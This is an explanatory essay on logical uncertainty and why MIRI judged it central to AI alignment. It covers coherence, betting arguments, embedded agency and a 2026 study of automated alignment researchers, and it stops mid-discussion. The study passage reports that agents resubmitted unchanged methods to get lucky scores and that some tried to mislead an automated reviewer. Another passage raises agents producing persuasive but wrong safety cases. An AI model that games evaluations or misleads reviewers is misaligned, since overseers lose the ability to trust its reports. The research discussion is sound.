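# Why logical uncertainty was judged central to AI alignment, and how that judgement changed

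## What logical uncertainty is and why probability theory leaves it out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate it with a box that contains a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in through one chute and drops out of one of two others. An observer who doesn't know what machine is inside cannot say which. If she is given the blueprint, she knows every lever and the rules by which it moves, but if the machine is complicated enough she still cannot say where the ball will come out, because she lacks the time or computing power to work it through. Standard probability theory describes her uncertainty well before she sees the blueprint but not afterwards, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where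 the ball will come out.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper as a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. MIRI uses "alignment" to mean making such a system reliably pursue its makers' aims, assuming those aims are good. The agenda listed logical uncertainty as one of four topics under "highly reliable agent designs", and MIRI also gave it a separate report, the third of six that set out the agenda. That report's abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reprints, states that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that no satisfactory theory of it yet exists.

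### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Empirical uncertainty is the ordinary kind of uncertainty, about facts in the world that you have not observed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains how logical uncertainty differs, using the example of a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. Or you might know the input too and still be unsure, because the program runs a very long search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unproved conjecture about the prime numbers) and you have not had time to work out whether the search succeeds. This second uncertainty is logical, because you could resolve it by thinking, without observing anything new, whereas you would have to look at the coin to resolve the first.

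Uncertainty is logical if more computation, with no new observation, would remove it. Many real situations mix logical and empirical uncertainty. A poker player who does not know her opponent's cards is empirically uncertain. If she could see the cards but had no time to work out which hands they make, her remaining uncertainty would be logical.

In the second case, the program's output is already fixed, but the reasoner hasn't found out what it is. The output isn't random, and any claim about it is either true or false. Fuzzy logic, which people sometimes confuse with this subject, deals with statements that can be partly true.

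People deal with logical uncertainty all the time, and often rather well. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) that most of us, if asked for the 10^100th digit of pi, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. We would do so even though the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. Asked whether some huge number N is prime, a mathematician who has not yet tried dividing it by anything will say the probability is about 1 in ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number around 10^100. A theory of logical uncertainty ought to explain why these are good answers, and why it would be a bad answer to give a 7 a probability of 9/10 for no reason.

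### What coherence rules out

A bounded reasoner has limited computing time and memory, as every person and computer does. A logically omniscient reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. People usually describe omniscient reasoners unintentionally, by requiring a condition called coherence that looks harmless.

To state it, fix a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which is expressive enough to make claims about computer programs. Then assign a probability P to every sentence in its language. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call the assignment coherent if it meets two main conditions:

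- If the theory proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that a sentence and its negation have probabilities that sum to one. Another way to picture coherence goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman's 1964 paper, *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. It starts with every possible way of marking all the sentences true or false without contradiction, keeping everything the theory proves marked true. Logicians call each such marking a complete, consistent theory. A coherent assignment is a probability distribution over these markings, and the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the markings in which it is marked true.

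Now take a program that halts after a trillion steps and prints either 0 or 1. You have read the code but not run it. Suppose it would in fact print 1.

1. Each step of the run follows from the previous step by a fixed rule, and Peano arithmetic can verify every application of the rule. A complete record of the run therefore amounts to a proof, an extremely long one, of the sentence "the program prints 1".
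2. That sentence is a theorem, so its probability must be 1.
3. Peano arithmetic also proves that the program does not print both digits. The probabilities of "prints 0" and "prints 1" therefore add up to at most 1, which leaves exactly 0 for "prints 0".
4. If the program would in fact print 0, the same argument runs with the digits swapped.

Coherence does not depend on whether anybody has found the proof. Anyone who answers "one half" is incoherent whichever digit the program prints, while someone who says "certainly 1" on a whim happens to give the coherent answer. The same is true of every sentence that the theory proves or refutes, including every claim about a particular digit of pi.

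Coherence allows uncertainty only about undecidable sentences, which the theory can neither prove nor refute. One example, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, is the sentence that expresses its consistency. A coherent assignment can give that sentence any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and Yuan points out that someone who comes to accept the sentence can revise the assignment in the usual way. But a bounded reasoner mostly needs to be uncertain about sentences it could prove or refute if it had more computing time, and coherence forbids that uncertainty.

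Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating beliefs, cannot describe how someone learns from a theorem. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H and E) divided by P(E). If E is a theorem, P(E) is already 1 and P(H and E) is just P(H), so learning E changes nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues recount in *Logical Induction* that hearing of a 1995 result by Ramaré, that every even number is the sum of at most six primes, tempted them to raise their confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. But a coherent reasoner working in a theory that proves Ramaré's result would have given it probability 1 before Ramaré proved it, so hearing of it could not change the reasoner's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture.

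Yet this sort of reasoning looks sensible when written out. The philosopher David Corfield, in a comment under Yuan's post, imagines a student who has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and who is 50% sure of it. A friend tells her that when the height is set to zero, her formula gives the right area for a flat ring. If she had thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this check, then her probability that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and her confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This reasonable answer comes from applying Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, but the calculation uses a probability that the theory does not allow. Whether the formula passes the check is a provable or refutable fact, so a coherent reasoner would have given it a probability of 1 or 0 instead of 0.6.

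### The betting argument

The best-known reason to accept coherence is an argument about betting that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. In this argument, a person's probability for a claim is the price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. If her prices break the laws of probability, a bettor can put together a set of trades that each seem fair to her but together lose her money in every possible case. Such a set is called a Dutch book, and Ramsey and de Finetti took vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

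This argument also applies to a person who will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the billionth digit of pi is 7. The bettor works out the digit on a computer. If it is not 7, he sells her a thousand tickets for 100 dollars and never pays out. If it is 7, he buys a thousand tickets from her for 100 dollars and collects 1,000, so he is certain to profit either way. At any price of p dollars, she loses p on each ticket if the digit is not 7 and 1 − p if it is. She therefore avoids a loss only if her price is zero when the digit is not 7 and one dollar when it is, and to be sure of setting the right price she must know the digit. The same holds for every question that computation could answer, so the argument implies that every bounded reasoner is irrational.

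In the classical argument, a loss is certain if it happens in every logically possible case. The digit of pi could not have been anything else, so there is only one case to consider, and she loses in it. A bettor who had peeked at a coin could also take money from someone who priced heads at 50 cents, but that loss is not certain in this sense, because the coin could have landed the other way, and nobody would call her irrational for it. Yet in both cases the bettor seems simply to have known more than she did. The classical argument assumes logical omniscience when it treats the peek as extra information but not the hours of computing.

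The betting argument is still useful in part. Suppose the person prices each of the ten possible digits at 12 cents. A bettor who has computed nothing can sell her one ticket for each digit, collect 1.20 dollars, pay out one dollar on the winning ticket, and keep 20 cents. She could have caught this mistake by adding ten numbers. If she prices all ten tickets at 10 cents, only a bettor who does the long computation can exploit her. Yuan calls the argument's full demand much too strong for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. The two sets of prices suggest weakening it by considering how much computing a bettor needs to exploit her. *Logical Induction* builds its theory on a condition of that kind.

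Some philosophers accept this conclusion and keep logical omniscience as a standard of ideal rationality that real people fall short of, as they do of other ideals. This position is consistent, but it is a poor guide for a bounded reasoner. If the billionth digit happens to be a 7, an ideal reasoner would be certain of it, so guessing a probability of 90% without any grounds comes closer to the ideal than carefully arriving at 10%.

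### Who saw the problem first

Interest in logical uncertainty predates AI safety research. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good considered ways to loosen probability theory for reasoners with limited powers of deduction. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the book among the forerunners of *Logical Induction*. In a 1977 paper on computer chess, Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone. A chess player, for example, knows the rules and can see the whole position, but her estimate of who is winning still changes as she calculates.

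Gaifman's 1964 paper supplied much of the mathematics and made it possible to treat probabilities on logical sentences as rigorously as probabilities on events. Most later work starts from his framework, including work that tries to remove its assumption of logical omniscience.

The complaint about pi is also old. The summary of Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* gives a version due to the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed requiring certainty about a logical truth only from someone who knows that it is a logical truth. Under this rule, the person in the betting example may keep her price of 10 cents until she learns the digit.

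Hacking's change removes the absurd demand but doesn't specify what to believe in the meantime, an objection Garrabrant and colleagues make to several proposals of this type, including his. No computable procedure can be coherent, but some produce estimates that become coherent in the limit. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues show that this weaker condition has a related problem, which is that it doesn't restrict the estimates made before a computation finishes, the only time they are useful. A procedure could give the trillion-step program a 99.9% chance of printing the wrong digit until the run finished, then switch to the right answer, and still be coherent in the limit.

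Gaifman returned to the subject in a 2004 article, forty years after his first paper, and sketched a way for reasoners with limited resources to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein cite the article for the claim that almost all practical reasoning takes place under some form of logical uncertainty, and they apply that claim to machines more intelligent than people.

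## The general argument that safe AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein held that designers could not justify trusting a very capable AI system without a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power ought to reason. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. A capable agent does almost all of its reasoning under logical uncertainty.
2. Testing alone cannot justify confidence that such an agent will behave well.
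3. To justify that confidence, its designers must know exactly which abstract problem the system solves, and why they should expect it to succeed.
4. No existing theory states that problem for a bounded reasoner.

They concluded that researchers should work out the missing theory before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

### Why tests are not enough

The premise about reasoning is easy to accept. An agent that works out the consequences of a plan, predicts what a piece of software will do or asks what an observation implies is drawing conclusions from what it already knows, and it rarely has time to draw them all. The same is true of an accountant or a chess program, so the premise shows only that logical uncertainty is everywhere. But if nearly all useful reasoning is of this kind, any useful AI system must already be fairly good at it, whether or not its makers have a theory,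 so the argument's other premises have to explain why that isn't enough.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that extensive testing, plus a gut feeling that the good behaviour will continue, is not enough for a system smarter than people. They cite an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, had to make an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant. A system smarter than people could find far stranger solutions, and its mistakes could be catastrophic.

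This shows that designers need some grounds for confidence besides tests, but not that those grounds must be a formal theory of reasoning. Soares later described the danger in milder terms, writing in 2017 that he did not expect advanced AI code to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone ran it. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely not work, or would be misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He worried about a team that could see its system was misaligned but had no idea how to fix it in a reasonable time.

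### Poe, Shannon and chess

Soares and Fallenstein ask for a "formal understanding" that includes both a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. The explanation has to wait for a practical design, but they thought researchers could start on the statement immediately. They used the history of computer chess to show why such a statement would be useful.

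In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. He argued that Charles Babbage's machine could calculate with gears because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he said, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if one player's move did, the opponent's reply would not. Poe concluded that only a thinking being could play chess. The Turk did have a person inside it, but Poe was wrong that no machine could play chess.

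Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea in 1950. A player could list every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each move, and continue until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The player would then work backwards through this tree, labelling each position with the result that is best for the player if it is the player's turn, or worst for the player if it is the opponent's. The labels would show which move is best. Every step is mechanical, but the full tree is far too large to build.

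Suppose a simple chess program counts the pieces on each side and prefers positions in which it has more. Without Shannon's tree, its programmer can say only that this often seems to help. The tree lets her say that the count estimates the label the full search would give the position, and look for positions where the estimate fails, such as those where a player gives up the queen to force checkmate. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic without these concepts, and they wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

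A critic could use the same example to argue that engineers may need no theory beyond a description of what an unlimited reasoner would do. The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw, so a program that estimates this is reasoning under logical uncertainty. Yet programmers built excellent chess programs from Shannon's ideal, heuristics and many test games, without a theory of logical uncertainty.

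The best reply is that a chess program can treat the game as separate from itself, while an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. It therefore has to predict its own computation, among other things, and cannot even in principle hold the complete tree of possibilities. Soares and Fallenstein call this "inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty". If they are right, a theory of the ideal embedded agent has to describe a bounded reasoner from the start.

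They had good reason to say in 2014 that no such theory existed. Their model of a well-stated problem was Ray Solomonoff's 1964 account of prediction, which specifies the possible worlds (every computable environment), how likely each one is (simpler ones are likelier) and how to score a predictor (by its guesses about the next observation). But Solomonoff's predictor is not part of the world it predicts. Game theory and Bayesian networks, like standard probability theory, assume logical omniscience. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive starting distribution for probabilities on logical sentences in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then shown that no computable procedure can approximate it.

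It is less clear how much theory has to come before practice. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an earlier version of the agenda, says it is "crucial that the theory come first" where mistakes can cost lives. The later version calls only for "certain theoretical insights". Both versions acknowledge that in many fields application came before theory.

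Informed critics disagreed with MIRI mainly about whether designers need a principled account of the system's reasoning. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess some of MIRI's papers. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He thought both sides expected the first smarter-than-human systems to arrive without anyone having a strong principled understanding of how they reason. The four premises don't settle the two questions on which he thought the sides disagreed: how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI comes first.

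### What the theory was for

MIRI's researchers gave several reasons for wanting a theory of logical uncertainty. Some concern the design of a future AI system, others the open problems that depend on such a theory, and others the clarity of people's thinking. An objection to one of these reasons often does not affect the others.

Soares gave the broadest version of the design rationale in 2016, when he wrote that the whole AI problem is a particular problem of logical uncertainty. The problem can be described with a function f from the rational numbers to the real numbers, where the input encodes the agent's next action and the output is how good the universe will be if the agent takes it. The agent has to find an input that makes the output large. The definition of f already determines its value for every action, so an agent that cannot tell which of three actions scores highest is uncertain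 about what the definition implies.

Real agents are also ignorant of facts about the world, but Soares fitted much of this ignorance into the same scheme by dividing it into uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail, which is logical, and uncertainty about where in the universe one is. On this account, designers need a theory of logical uncertainty to know how to search for good inputs. They also need a theory of decisions to know which f is right, because "if the agent takes that action" can mean more than one thing.

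This description seems accurate, but it is too broad. Planning a delivery route and training a neural network are also searches for inputs that make some function large or small, and engineers do both every day without a theory of logical uncertainty. The argument also needs to explain what goes wrong without the theory, which the description doesn't do. Soares didn't expect a real system to run MIRI's algorithms, either. When a reviewer complained that one of them took exponential time, he answered that MIRI was not looking for practical methods, and that a computable algorithm was progress over earlier, uncomputable ideals. So the design rationale is about an ideal for real systems to approximate, like Shannon's tree.

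A reviewer had guessed at another such reason. Agents that can rewrite themselves might eventually do so to fit the correct theory of bounded reasoning, so it would be safer to build them that way from the start. Soares found this fairly plausible, but it was not one of his main concerns. He agreed more with the reviewer's simpler suggestion that methods with better theoretical grounding are likely to be safer.

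MIRI also cared about logical uncertainty because it thought other problems couldn't be solved without a theory of it. Soares and Fallenstein thought such a theory was needed to describe how an embedded agent should learn about its world, and to say what would have happened if a deterministic program had chosen differently. They also expected an agent to need to reason under logical uncertainty to evaluate a successor smarter than itself. If one unsolved problem blocks several others, solving it is worthwhile even if no AI system ever uses the solution directly. But its importance then depends on the importance of the problems it blocks, and a critic who thinks real systems will never run into those problems has no reason on these grounds to care about logical uncertainty.

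It was also unclear which problem had to be solved first. A reviewer argued that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty, and not the other way round. Soares disagreed, but he also described MIRI's work on self-reference as mainly a way to understand reasoning with limited powers of deduction. That description makes self-reference a means of studying logical uncertainty, although progress on logical uncertainty was supposed to unblock the work on self-reference.

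The argument from clarity requires the smallest claim about future machines. In an email that Soares reprinted with his comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, wrote that progress in AI safety mainly looks like progress in "conceptual clarity". His example was an off switch. People begin by joking that holding the switch might be dangerous. Later they realise that nobody knows how to specify an agent that is indifferent to whether someone presses the switch. Later still they solve that problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, and only much later for real machine learning systems. Yudkowsky thought most of the benefit to the world came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open.

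This explains how MIRI chose its problems, which puzzled outsiders. Soares said that its researchers mostly imagined designing an aligned AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles they could not overcome even then, rather than imagining a disaster and reasoning back to its cause. In 2017 he applied this to logical uncertainty, in reply to a sceptical assessment by Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project. He said MIRI worked on the problem because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face both logical and empirical uncertainty, and because he thought a broad understanding of how the system reasons would help keep its internal processes aimed at its operators' objectives. MIRI did not have in mind a concrete failure that would probably follow if developers didn't understand logical uncertainty.

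Dewey asked for examples of failures that the research would address. MIRI's side answered that it had predictable kinds of failure in mind, such as a system pursuing a measure that tracks the intended goal while the system is weak but diverges from it once the system is strong. MIRI expected better theory to help with many such failures at once, and did not expect each open problem to correspond neatly to one failure. That is a reasonable way to defend basic research, but it makes the claim hard to check, because no particular accident or success would show whether it is true.

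### Deconfusion

In 2018 MIRI gave the case from clarity a name, "deconfusion". Nate Soares, in a strategy update written with colleagues, defined it as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He recalled that at ten he had been confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. One puzzle was what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "eight plus infinity equals infinity". By twenty he could think about infinity coherently. He wasn't a better mathematician than those of 1700, but later ones such as Georg Cantor had worked out the concepts and he could learn them.

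He also pointed to Yudkowsky's essay *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which describes people trying to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus. They might well build powerful rockets, but they would lack the concepts to say what aiming one at the Moon involves, and a researcher who studied idealised motion would seem to be ignoring the engineering. Soares believed that AI was in this state. He suspected that current ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" were too imprecise for anyone to direct a very powerful system safely, however much they cared about safety. He also thought that researchers could build such a system by trial and error without making those ideas precise, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it.

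The analogy makes the rationale easier to understand but adds no evidence for it. We know that Newton's mechanics applies to rockets, but MIRI and its critics disagreed about whether a theory of ideal reasoning applies to the AI systems that people build. Soares acknowledged that people had to judge the progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most people outside MIRI would see the work as purely academic. He also said that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, without fully explaining how such reasoning works.

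Deconfusion mostly restated a motive that was there from the beginning. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that theory supplies conceptual tools and helps ensure that people ask the right questions, and Yudkowsky's email about conceptual clarity came two years before the new word. But the emphasis changed. In 2014 designers were supposed to state the abstract problem and then explain why their system solved it, so that the theory would help justify trust in that particular system. In 2018 the stated aim was to give future developers an unobstructed view of the problem. This weaker claim is easier to defend against the objection that real systems will look nothing like the theory, but it is also harder to test, because almost any interesting theorem might make somebody less confused.

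### Which problems to choose, and which to leave to machines

The need for theory could justify a great deal of research, so Soares and Fallenstein limited the agenda mainly to problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment, and unsafe to delegate to AI systems.

Logical uncertainty was considered tractable because researchers could make progress at once on concrete questions, such as how to assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, a subject with a literature going back to the 1950s. Soares later explained that MIRI used logic because mathematicians had good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7". He said that practical advanced systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based" and that MIRI would happily switch to better tools.

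Logical uncertainty also met the criterion of being uncrowded, since few people worked on it. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already working on it. Soares said that MIRI's most interesting results came from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". But a field may be uncrowded because people have overlooked a good opportunity or because other experts have looked at it and found it unpromising, and this criterion cannot distinguish between the two.

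Focus was the hardest criterion to meet. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that logical uncertainty sounded to some people like generic AI research. They replied that a theory might help people build intelligent systems of every kind but would make aligned ones "markedly easier" to design. They argued that developers might reach superintelligence with heuristics nobody understands, but would probably be unable to align the result. This reply assumes that alignment requires theoretical understanding, which is the point in dispute.

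An adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project made a sharper objection in 2016, arguing that a system that misses some class of patterns can be safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty. A system guaranteed to find every pattern eventually might still be dangerous on a finite computing budget, because it could treat something false as certain until it had computed for longer. Soares answered that MIRI was trying to fill the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, not aiming for perfection. That clarifies the goal but doesn't show that filling those gaps helps safety more than capability.

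The remaining option was to delegate the problem to AI systems, which Soares and Fallenstein expected to do much of the later research in computer science. They were willing to delegate computer vision, since a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision was poor. But they gave two reasons why some alignment work is different. First, an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot safely do any research for them, least of all research on how to remove that incentive. Second, it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is. Programmers who have probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Without the theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would struggle to judge the answer. In 2014, there was no comparable theory of reasoning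 under logical uncertainty, so delegating that problem would have carried the same risk.

### The delegation premise in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and revise their methods on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The AI company Anthropic announced the work in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, and asked whether language models could help to align themselves.

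In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. The agents shared their results but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

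Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing the fault in only one setting. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

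For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

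The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. It is harder to discount their finding that the agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction.

They also had a model work on a slightly more capable one, which is closer to the situation Soares and Fallenstein had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

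These results refute the blanket claim that machines cannot do useful alignment research. They also count against the idea that people first need a theory of how the machine reasons, since nobody has such a theory for Claude. But the 2014 premise concerned tasks that people do not know how to specify, whereas here people had specified the task in advance by choosing the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered a good deal, because methods that agents had tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise. The paper's narrower alternative title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the finding better. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

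Chen and colleagues tested the worry about deceptive agents only mildly. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step. None of these became a reported method. But, as the researchers point out, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that do.

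The evidence on open-ended questions is thinner and less favourable to the machines. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases are very few, and the agents failed because they lacked ability, which later agents may not. Soares and Fallenstein were worried instead about systems that are good enough to produce a convincing answer when nobody can tell whether it is right.

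*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops that worry for present-day AI. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and an agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. One such task is deciding how much can be inferred from test results about a system's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test. Agents could therefore produce a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system without intending to deceive anyone or cause harm.

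Research on logical uncertainty includes crisp tasks, such as proving that a procedure has a stated property, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding which property a trustworthy reasoner should have. An agent could write a proof for people to check. But checking a proof that a procedure is coherent in the limit, for example, would not reveal that this condition is too weak to be useful because it leaves out what a bounded reasoner needs. Someone has to notice that, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether agents can.

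## Agents that reason about their own code

The argument that even an ideal reasoner must be bounded depends on the agent being embedded in its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but for any game he knows what each sequence of button presses would do, so all his uncertainty is empirical. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and her choice is an event in it.

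### Why a perfect physical theory is not enough

Suppose Emmy knows the exact laws of physics, the universe's initial state, and her own location in it. She has no empirical uncertainty, and a textbook Bayesian in her position would know everything that will ever happen. But Emmy has to calculate what will happen with a brain or processor that is only a tiny part of that universe. She can only approximate, so she will be unsure of most of what her theory implies.

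The theory implies, among other things, what Emmy herself will do. She could store a description of herself, because a program can contain a complete copy of its own source code. But if she simulates the universe in full detail, the simulation will reach the moment when the simulated Emmy starts her own simulation, which contains another, and the calculation will never reach her decision.

Shortcuts often avoid this regress. A person can tell what she will order for lunch without simulating her brain. But no shortcut works for every program. For example, a program could read a prediction of its own next move, then go right if the prediction is "left" and left if the prediction is "right". Any prediction it reads will be wrong, whether it comes from an observer or from part of the program's own code, and a faster computer doesn't help. The program's behaviour is still knowable, because an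 observer who keeps her forecast to herself can be correct every time. Alan Turing used an argument of the same form in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. Competition produces similar cases. If two people play rock-paper-scissors to win, they cannot both predict each other's moves correctly, because each would then choose the move that beats the other's.

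### AIXI and reflective oracles

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known model of an ideal agent. It avoids these problems by placing the agent outside its environment, like Alexei. It combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with planning. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose the next action, it considers every program that could be generating what it receives and discards those that don't fit its history so far. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. For each possible action, it calculates the total reward it expects up to some final step if it keeps choosing as well as it can, and it takes the action with the highest total.

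AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so the possibilities it considers include neither itself nor another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is like a person playing a video game who assumes that nothing in the game can change how she makes decisions.

The simplest repair is to make AIXI treat its own actions as part of the data it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers usually assumed this would fail, without proving it. They analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in a very simple world that repeats each action back to the agent. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent's model never becomes permanently confident that the world works this way. But these sequences are uncomputable, and the proof lets an adversary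 choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether this defect would ever affect its behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that the model can learn any deterministic computable world if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Prediction becomes harder still when the world contains several agents. If two agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither run ever finishes. Computability theorists imagine devices called oracles, which answer questions that no ordinary program can settle. A standard oracle can determine whether any ordinary program halts, but not whether every program that consults the oracle halts. That requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation for programs that consult it. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective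 oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program's chance of outputting 1 is greater than a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if the chance is exactly p. Suppose the contrary program asks whether its own chance of going left is greater than one half, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. A constant answer would be wrong, because the program would always go right after a yes and always go left after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's chance of going left is exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction. Game theory resolves rock-paper-scissors in the same way, by having each player choose each move with probability one third.

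With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter call this an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agency, mainly because a computer can approximate one such oracle with answers that eventually converge. But the agent in this theory still has unlimited computing power and knows every consequence of its beliefs. Reflective oracles remove the paradoxes of self-reference, but they don't help an agent that lacks the computing power to work out those consequences. This suggests that embedded reasoning involves logical uncertainty because the agent's computing power is limited, rather than because of self-reference.

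### What would happen if a program did something else

Emmy has to choose actions as well as make predictions, and choosing seems to require comparing what would happen if she took each action. But as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a deterministic agent will take only one action, and its code already determines which. To evaluate the others, it has to consider situations that its own code rules out.

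They illustrate the difficulty with a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide to cooperate or defect without communicating. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Now let both players be copies of the same deterministic program, running on separate computers with the same input.

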